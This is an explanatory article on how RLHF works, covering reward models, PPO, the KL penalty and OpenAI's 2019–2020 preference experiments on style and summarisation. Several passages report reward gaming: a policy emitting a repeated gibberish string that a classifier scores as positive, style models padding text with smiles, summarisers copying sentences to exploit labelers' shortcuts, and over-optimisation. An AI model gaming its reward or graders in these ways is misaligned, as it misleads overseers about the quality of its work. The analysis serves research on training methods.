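# Training language models on human preferences: from summaries and instructions to style, humour and fiction

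## How human comparisons are turned into training for a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. Paid workers, called labelers, read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a score that predicts labelers' preferences. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Researchers at OpenAI established the method for language in studies from 2019, 2020 and 2022, and the company used it to train ChatGPT.

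Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the origin of RLHF to problems that are hard to specify. People often know which of two answers they prefer but cannot write a rule for choosing it. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Lambert describes the role of preference training in this mix as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to measure.

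The method began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They used 900 of these choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a movement with no ready-made reward formula.

### The language model as a policy

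A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Developers start with pretraining. They run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

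Pretraining produces a model that continues documents rather than one that answers questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and 2009 as a calendar year. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

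Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first stage of that further training. People write example answers to a range of prompts, or developers gather existing ones, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. It learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a robot or a game player chooses what to do. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated the language model itself as the policy, written π(y|x), the probability that the model produces answer y when given prompt x. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the situation as the text so far and a move as the choice of one token, which is then appended to the text. A chess program also gets a result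 at the end of the game, but text generation comes with no such result, so developers have to build the reward from data from people.

### What imitation leaves out

One might hope to avoid all this by collecting better examples and imitating them. The trouble lies in what the imitation objective measures. For every token in an example answer, supervised fine-tuning charges the model a loss of

−log P(token | text before it)

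where the logarithm is the natural one, as it is throughout. Suppose an example summary contains the sentence "The firm bought its rival in 2019." One model gives "bought" a probability of 0.5 and puts the other 0.5 on "acquired". Another model gives "2019" a probability of 0.5 and puts the rest on "2018". Both incur a loss of 0.69 at the doubtful word. Yet the worst that the former can do is choose a synonym, while the latter gets the date wrong half the time.

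In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) object mainly that training a model to imitate human-written examples uses an objective that does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking one synonym over another. They add that it rewards the model for putting probability on every human example, including the poor ones. If a fifth of the examples are careless, a model that imitates perfectly will be careless a fifth of the time. They also point out that the model continues human-written text during training but its own text in use, so an early slip can lead to passages unlike anything in the examples.

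In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that developers want a model to be able to recognise a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Predicting text well is therefore different from answering well, and training on more text does not remove the difference. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the pretraining objective, predicting the next token of a web page, differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

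A model that learns only from demonstrations also has little to help it surpass the people who wrote them. Far more people can recognise a good short story than can write one. One of Christiano and colleagues' aims was a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it.

Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce one specific answer token by token, while RLHF uses judgments of whole answers. These judgments teach the model which of several answers is better and what to avoid. For example, a labeler comparing two summaries can accept a synonym but reject a wrong date.

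### Why labelers compare and do not score

Marks out of ten are hard to keep consistent, even though they seem more informative than comparisons. Two readers may give the same text different marks, and one reader's standards may shift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially in the robot tasks. They also tested how the choice affected learning, using the tasks' true rewards in place of human answers. On the robot tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked with text, also found that people struggled to make fine distinctions on a numerical scale, and synthetic tests showed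 comparisons to be almost as useful as numerical scores.

The main reason to use comparisons is that people can make them reliably, but they don't record how strongly a labeler prefers one answer. A labeler who finds one joke hilarious and the other unfunny leaves the same record as one who slightly prefers the first. The data can reflect strength of preference only indirectly, through how often labelers make the same choice between similar answers.

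### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeler preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

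Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

The reward model has to produce these scores. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer that assigns probabilities to tokens, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number after reading the prompt and the whole answer. They then train it on the comparisons with the loss

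loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring answer. If the labeler does so, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chooses the other answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss. Each comparison pushes on the gap between the two scores, and the push is stronger when the predicted probability of the labeler's choice was lower. At a gap of 0.8, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first answer is 0.69, so choosing that answer widens the gap with a push of 0.31 (one minus 0.69), while choosing the second narrows it with a push of 0.69. Over many comparisons, the pushes balance when the predicted probabilities match how often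 labelers choose each answer. If 69 of 100 labelers prefer the first answer, the gap settles at about 0.8.

The same idea applies when labelers choose among more than two answers. The probability of picking an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the answers' scores. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four answers at a time so that each prompt a labeler read yielded more information.

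Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change any prediction. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the answers their labelers had written averaged zero. If a limerick scores 1.2 and a condolence letter scores 0.4, this does not show that the limerick is the better piece of writing. Comparisons alone also cannot show whether the sampled answers to a prompt are all excellent or all bad.

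Using a single score for each answer also involves assumptions about people. If labelers prefer A to B with probability 0.69, and B to C with the same probability, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C with probability 0.83, because the two score gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6. But if a group tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, no set of scores can represent the pattern, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If half of the labelers love dry humour and hate puns while the other half feel the reverse, the fitted gap between the two kinds of joke is also zero, as it would be if no labeler had a preference.

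The training method must also allow for labelers' mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that errors vanish as the gap between two options grows, but a tired labeler can press the wrong button on an easy case. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer from a labeler was random.

### Moving the policy towards higher scores

With a reward model in hand, the aim is to change the policy so that its answers score well on average. For a given prompt, the average is

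average reward = sum over all possible answers y of π(y|x) × R(x, y)

where R is the reward for the answer. There are far too many possible answers to list. Nor can the usual method of training a neural network, which follows small changes in the output back to the parameters, pass through the act of picking a word, because a word is either picked or not.

The way round this is an identity from elementary calculus. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Applied to each term of the sum, this gives

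slope of average reward = average, over answers sampled from the policy, of R(x, y) × slope of log π(y|x)

Researchers call the left-hand side the policy gradient, and the right-hand side is something a computer can estimate. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, log π(y|x) is a sum over its tokens. The procedure is therefore short:

1. Sample an answer from the policy.
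2. Score it.
3. Raise the probability of each of its tokens if the score is good, or lower it if the score is bad, in proportion to the score.
4. Repeat with many prompts and answers.

The method requires only a score for each answer, not the reason for it, so a learned model of human preferences can provide the score that the rules would provide in a game.

"Good" and "bad" need a standard, however. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the policy gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.7. If training used the raw rewards, drawing the middle answer would raise its probability, which is reasonable because its reward is above average. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences between the answers unchanged, but every draw would then raise the probability of the answer drawn, and the worst answer would be pushed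 up almost as strongly as the best. The right direction would emerge only after averaging over a great many draws.

Subtracting the average reward fixes this. The three answers then count as −0.7, +0.3 and +1.3, and adding a constant to all the rewards does not change these values. Each value is the answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. Subtracting such a baseline reduces the noise in the update but leaves its average direction unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one and a uniform push on all of them cancels out.

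Using one advantage for the whole text is still crude for long answers, because a dull opening gets the same credit as a brilliant last line. Developers can assign credit more finely with a value function, another learned model that estimates after each token what reward the finished answer will probably receive. They train it by regression on the rewards that the policy's own samples receive.

Suppose the value function predicts a score of 0.7 for a joke before the first word, 0.6 after the set-up and 1.8 after the punch line, and the finished joke scores 2. The set-up then has an advantage of −0.1, the punch line +1.2, and the ending +0.2. These add up to 1.3, the advantage of the whole answer. Practical versions combine these step-by-step changes with changes measured over longer stretches of the answer.

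Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value function so that its erratic early updates could not damage the policy. They started that network as a copy of the reward model. This makes sense, since the reward model scores a finished summary and the value function predicts that score from an unfinished one.

### PPO and the clipped update

Sampling answers from a large model takes a lot of compute, and using each batch for several updates reduces the sampling needed. But the policy gradient holds only for answers drawn from the current policy, and after one update the batch comes from an older one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large changes to the policy. The paper's remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), became the training algorithm of all three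 OpenAI studies.

PPO tracks, for every sampled token, the ratio between its probability under the policy now and its probability under the policy that produced the batch. The ratio starts at 1. Writing A for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function cuts off values outside the stated range and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. Consider a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the batch was drawn. If its advantage is positive, training gains by raising the probability, but only up to 0.12. Beyond that the clipped term stays constant and there is nothing more to gain from this token. If the advantage is negative, the gain from lowering the probability likewise stops at 0.08.

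Taking the smaller of the two terms also matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose this token has a negative advantage, but updates aimed at other tokens have raised its probability to 0.15. The unclipped term is then the smaller, so PPO uses it, which pushes the probability back down. PPO therefore ignores a large change only when the change would improve the objective.

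Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They rescaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Repeated updates with no restraint averaged −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that instead penalised distance from the previous policy averaged 0.74. These tests provide no direct evidence about language tasks. The formula has lasted, although InstructGPT's successors have partly moved to other algorithms. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an alternative, still describes the clip as a way to approximate a strict limit on each update without the heavier computation that earlier methods required.

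### The KL penalty

Clipping restrains a single round of updates. A thousand rounds, each within bounds, can still carry the policy a very long way from where it began. The OpenAI studies therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charged the policy for moving away from it. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the answer loses 2.3β. If an answer has become rarer, it gains a little. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

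Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It encourages the policy to keep exploring rather than collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. Outside that range the reward model's scores are extrapolations, and training a policy to maximise them can produce answers that score higher but that people like less, a failure known as over-optimisation.

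These purposes are easy to confuse because both concern a policy that has changed too much. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) separates them with a thought experiment. If a reward model captured human preferences perfectly, the best possible policy without a penalty would still give only the highest-scoring answer every time. This would happen without any error in the scores, because the objective gives no credit for variety and any probability spent on the second-best answer lowers the expected score.

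The penalty had a further use in training for style. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labelers to judge only the style of a passage, and relied on the penalty for moving away from the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The penalty's effect depends on where it enters the calculation. The 2020 and 2022 studies included it in the reward, as in the formula above, while some later methods add it directly to the loss function. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the log-ratio gives the right gradient on average when it is in the reward, but that its gradient averages to zero when it is in the loss, so it does not restrain the model. In the paper's experiments, which trained models on mathematical problems, putting the log-ratio in the loss made several runs unstable.

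### What the best policy looks like

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows more clearly than the algorithm does what RLHF aims at. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation, and it is short. The quantity to maximise is the average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the two parts merge into −β times the average of log( π / (π_ref × exp(r/β)) ). Dividing the bottom of that fraction by Z turns it into π*, at the price of a constant. The objective is then

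β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals π*.

This example uses the three answers from before, with the policy's earlier probabilities as the reference model's probabilities. At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.2 × 7.39, which come to 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum of 2.79 gives the fourth column of the table.

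| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1, always giving answer C scores worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61 leaves a net 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the reference model and 1.03 for the mixture in the table. Halving β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, and C's share of the mixture rises to four answers in five.

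Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what a good answer looks like, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the result. In their view, RLHF works more because it brings the policy close to a target distribution than because it maximises reward. They even doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

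A small β is one cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's answers on a few typical ones, because it exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often and 69 labelers in 100 prefer the first, so that an accurate reward model scores it 0.8 higher. When the best policy tells one of the two jokes, it tells the first 69% of the time at β = 1, which matches the vote. This rises to 83% at β = 0.5 and 99.97% at β = 0.1, where a joke that nearly a third of the labelers preferred has almost disappeared.

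The other consequence concerns answers that the reference model rarely gives. The formula multiplies the reference probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays there, and an unlikely answer needs a large reward to become common. At β = 1, an answer a thousand times rarer than its rival must score 6.9 points higher to become equally likely, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means that 999 labelers in 1,000 prefer it. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.69 is enough, which corresponds to two labelers in three. Original writing tends to be improbable, so a heavy penalty works against it, but a light penalty lets the preference of a modest majority crowd out everything else.

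Real training only approximates this optimum. PPO works from a finite number of samples, and an answer that the policy never produces receives no reward, however much labelers would have liked it.

### Qualities with no fact to check

Labelers choose between outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. No step requires the output to be true, so in principle RLHF applies just as well to a non-factual quality, meaning a property such as style, humour or originality that people judge by taste and cannot check against a fact.

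In an example from Lambert, someone writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One answer tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another says that this sounds stressful, suggests a single run-through, and tells them to pick the one or two points that matter most and then rest. The advice is nearly the same but the tone differs, and no reference work can settle which tone is right. A program can check arithmetic or computer code and supply the reward, but for a eulogy or a limerick, developers have to rely almost entirely on people's reactions.

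What must be true of people's judgments for this procedure to improve such a quality?

Labelers are paid to read a few short texts and move on to the next set, and they have to perceive the quality in that time. This is easier with some qualities than others. A reader can tell at a glance whether a sentence is cheerful, but may need forty pages to find out whether a plot holds together.

Labelers also have to agree often enough to produce a gap in the scores. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, and that labelers who understood a task the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal. If 31 labelers in 100 choose the other answer, the loss function treats them the same way whether the question is one of fact or of taste. On a question of fact they have made a mistake, and the purpose of asking many people is to outvote them,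 but on a question of taste they may be a different audience.

A reward model learns whatever features of the text predict labelers' choices. If labelers like wit, and the witty answers in the data also happen to be longer, the model cannot distinguish wit from length using the comparisons alone. An outside check can expose such a confusion when labelers are judging facts, but the only way to check judgments of taste is to ask more people, who may share the same habits.

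Finally, the quality has to be present in a single answer, because the reward r(x, y) depends on one prompt and one answer, not on what the model wrote for anyone else. This works for clarity or warmth but less well for originality, since a joke can deserve to win its comparison and still be tiresome when every user gets it.

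## The 2019 experiments on cheerful and vivid prose

In OpenAI's first use of RLHF on language, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to write "positive and happy" prose and another to write "vividly descriptive" prose. They then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, with much more troubling results.

The style tasks used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had recently built, which is tiny by present standards. The model was pretrained on web text and then trained further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The resulting version served as both the starting point and the reference model. Given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book, the model had to continue it by 24 tokens, roughly one sentence.

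Labelers working through the data company Scale AI saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. For cheerfulness, their instructions were to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. For vividness, they were to judge physical details that convey what a scene looks, sounds or smells like, and to ignore abstract facts. They also had about 50 examples, labeled by the researchers, to cover what the instructions left out.

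The researchers also made the texts easier to judge by cutting each continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, so that labelers usually saw something like a finished sentence. During reinforcement learning, they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop in that range.

### What 5,000 comparisons achieved

To compare two models, the researchers generated two continuations from each model for each of 1,024 new excerpts. Three labelers each picked the best of the four continuations, and the majority decided which model won. The table gives the win rates of the models trained on 5,000 comparisons.

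| Opponent | Cheerful | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on an automatic sentiment classifier | 77% | no test |
| Model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons, some gathered during training | 50% | 48% |

Majority voting magnifies a lead. If each labeler independently favoured the trained model 78% of the time, a majority of three would favour it about 88% of the time. The trained model's advantage over the starting model is still large after allowing for this effect.

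Quadrupling the data made no clear difference, and neither did gathering new comparisons as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues gave no error bars because they could not estimate how much results varied between training runs, so differences of two or three points mean little. Performance began to suffer below 5,000 comparisons, although 2,500 gave good results for cheerfulness. The vivid model trained on 2,500 did badly, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning.

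To explain why so little data was enough, the researchers point to earlier work in which a language model trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. GPT-2 probably already had some internal representation of cheerful and gloomy writing, so the labelers' choices only had to single out a trait the model could recognise, which is much easier than teaching it a new one.

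The sentiment classifier in the table was trained to sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. The researchers first used it in place of people, training a smaller GPT-2 on the choices of a simulated labeler that always picked the continuation with the higher classifier score. It took 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the score. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, the researchers could also estimate the best possible policy by sampling many continuations and reweighting them. The trained policy still fell well short of this estimate after two million practice continuations, the number used in the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap.

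The classifier was a poor substitute for human taste in fiction, and its model's output suggests why. In one excerpt, a woman named Ailia looks up at a man called Gunnar and rises calmly to her feet. The classifier-trained model continued with "I love this whole room", which might have come from a positive customer review. Positive language in a review differs from happiness in a story, and human choices captured some of that difference. The comparison was not quite even, however, because the judges came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the winning model.

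### Smiles and body parts

One of the excerpts takes three characters to a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers behind the counter. The starting model continued:

> "Hello, I'm Pearl and this is my friend, Mike," said Pearl.

After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced:

> He turned to them with a smile. "Good afternoon, ladies. I'm Detective Inspector Jones.

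The new version is certainly more cheerful. It also promotes the constable to detective inspector.

Ziegler and colleagues print nine continuations of this kind, three for each of three randomly chosen excerpts. Seven of the nine mention a smile, compared with none of the starting model's nine. All nine of the vivid model's printed continuations name a part of the body, such as wide eyes, a wrinkled nose or fingers digging into flesh, compared with one of the starting model's nine. Smells, which the instructions mention, do not appear.

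Nine examples are a small sample, but they show how a policy can satisfy a request for happier prose by adding a smile, which is quick and reliable whatever the story is about. The labelers had no reason to object, since they judged each set of continuations separately and a smile was a good answer every time.

### The penalty as part of the task

The labelers' instructions for the style tasks asked about mood or physical detail and did not mention whether a continuation made sense. Keeping the text coherent was left to the KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues call "an important part of the task definition". The penalty discouraged departures from the reference model, so that training would mainly change the qualities the labelers were choosing for.

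Deciding how much change to allow therefore meant deciding what kind of writing they wanted. They set the target KL divergence at 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for vividness (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). During training, the program raised the penalty's weight β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per step.

At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely as it was under the reference model. If the change is spread evenly over 24 tokens, each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely. At 6 nats, the factor per token is under 1.3. The change need not be even, and a few words such as "smile" can account for much of it.

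*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues set β to zero and used the review classifier as the reward. The policy responded to every printed excerpt with the same string of words, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated the output 99.97% positive on average.

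They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of words random. The continuations varied slightly more from one to the next but were still gibberish. The penalty evidently contributed more than variety, because the reference model contains information about what English fiction looks like, which an entropy bonus lacks.

Some later methods omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out when teaching a model to solve mathematical problems through long written reasoning. A rule checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because such a model can move far from where it started. Odd-looking reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, but a happy sentence that has nothing to do with the story fails at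 the task, and the reward for happiness does not measure that failure.

The penalty preserves only what the reference model already does, as a programming error showed. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy still had an incentive to write natural language. It learned to write fluent text that labelers liked least. Because the researchers had instructed labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

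The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota assembly-line workers can pull when they see a fault. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not repair the reward. Here the penalty kept the prose fluent but did not correct its content.

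### Summaries that copied

The researchers gathered 60,000 labels for their main summarization models, twelve times as many as for style. They collected labels throughout training so that the reward model would keep up with the changing policy. One dataset contained Reddit posts with short summaries by their writers, and the other contained news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, although they had no built-in copying mechanism. They copied selectively. On Reddit, the summary began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The starting model skipped such openings too, so this is weak evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise important sentences.

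Labelers preferred these extracts to the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But a simple program that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries for including information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset. The trained models' summaries were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, against 6 on each for the starting model. A model that imitated human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. Its errors often came from swapping names or joining sentences in ways that made them false. The starting model copied some of the time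 and was accurate when it did, so labelers following the instructions rewarded copying, and training made it more common.

However, accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred copied text to human summaries. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports that the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers' other explanation is that labelers were checking for copying. Labelers want to work quickly, and spotting a familiar sentence takes much less time than reading an article and deciding whether a paraphrase is fair.

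Labelers may sometimes have had good reason to prefer extracts. One Reddit user wrote several paragraphs about a singer whose songs moved them almost to tears, and summarised them as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably prefer an extract from the post to that summary. This is harder to argue for the news articles, where labelers still preferred copied text by a wide margin.

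The speed of labeling made such habits hard to catch. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often learned only after a training run ended that quality had fallen. They concluded that data quality had been the main limit on their results and planned to collect labels in batches. Stiennon and colleagues changed the labeling procedure in their 2020 study.

### How far the judges agreed

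The researchers sent 5% of their questions to five different labelers, and two of the researchers later answered a sample of 100 themselves. The team then counted how often two people chose the same text out of four.

| Who chose | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

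Agreement on which sentence was happiest was only 38%, fairly close to chance, but the questions were difficult because all four texts came from the starting model and were often much alike. If every excerpt had one best continuation and mistakes fell evenly on the other three, labelers would have found the best one about 56% of the time, and the researchers about 78%. The final tests compared the trained model's output with the starting model's, where the difference in mood was easier to see. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out across 5,000 comparisons.

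Labelers may have made a systematic mistake on summaries, and such mistakes do not cancel out. If labelers had only applied the researchers' standard less carefully, they should have agreed with researchers more often than with each other, but less often than researchers agreed among themselves. The sentiment figures fit this pattern. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect if many of them used the same shortcut. The evidence is tentative because the margins of error on the researchers' figures are about five points, and the paper's main text describes the 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labelers.

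The summarisation and style models both did extremely well with the labelers whose choices had trained them, so the researchers could not have found the problem from these high win rates. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model fits the labelers' judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the researchers care about. The researchers could check summaries by counting copied sentences and comparing claims with the source, but they had no comparable check for cheerfulness.

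Still, the style result is probably less fragile than the summary result. A labeler in a hurry can judge the mood of one sentence about as well as a careful reader can, so there is less to gain from a shortcut. The instructions also described the desired trait almost completely. Labelers could recognize it immediately, and they agreed often enough for the reward model to learn from their judgments.

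Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives the training procedure some independent support. It reproduced the learning curves for both style tasks very closely, using substitutes for text datasets that had been partly lost. Those curves track the reward model's scores, so the match confirms that the optimisation works but does not show what new readers would think of the prose. Hugging Face did not try to fully reproduce the summaries because it found that training slow and brittle, and it had trouble reproducing the copying behaviour.

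The experiments show that a few thousand human choices can push a language model towards one familiar stylistic trait for the length of a sentence. Cheerfulness and physical detail are also unusually easy to increase by adding to the text. Wit or restraint can depend on what a writer leaves out, and 24 tokens are too few to show pacing.

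## The 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts

OpenAI returned to summarisation in 2020, a year after its labelers had taught a model to copy sentences from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 study, used larger models and supervised the labeling much more closely. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those written by people. The study also measured the effects of optimising a model too strongly against a reward model.

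The material came from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a one- or two-sentence summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers started with about three million such posts and kept those that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them about relationships. They kept the range of lengths narrow so that length would not dominate the judgments. They avoided training on news because copying an article's opening sentences already summarises it well, whereas the same method does badly on Reddit posts.

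"Learning to summarize from human feedback" defined the task as writing the best possible summary of a post in fewer than 48 tokens. A good summary faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and followed the design of GPT-3. For each size, supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit users' own summaries produced the reference model, which was also the starting point for the policy and the reward model. PPO then trained the policy on a million summaries it generated, with the KL penalty's weight β set to 0.05.

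### Training and checking the labelers

The team sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, instead of collecting labels during training as in 2019. It hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour, so they had one less reason to rush.

New labelers completed a paid training round in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

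Before seeing a post, labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. It also made it harder to judge a summary by spotting a familiar sentence. Labelers then chose between the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence.

On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The margins of error (two and four points, respectively) are too wide to tell which rate is higher, but the rates show no sign of the gap between labelers and researchers that appeared in 2019.

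Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison. Much of the disagreement may have come from details that one reader had missed, although people who talk a case over may also defer to one another. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison to cover more summaries, and it found that including even low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out. It released 64,832 comparisons.

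### What labelers preferred

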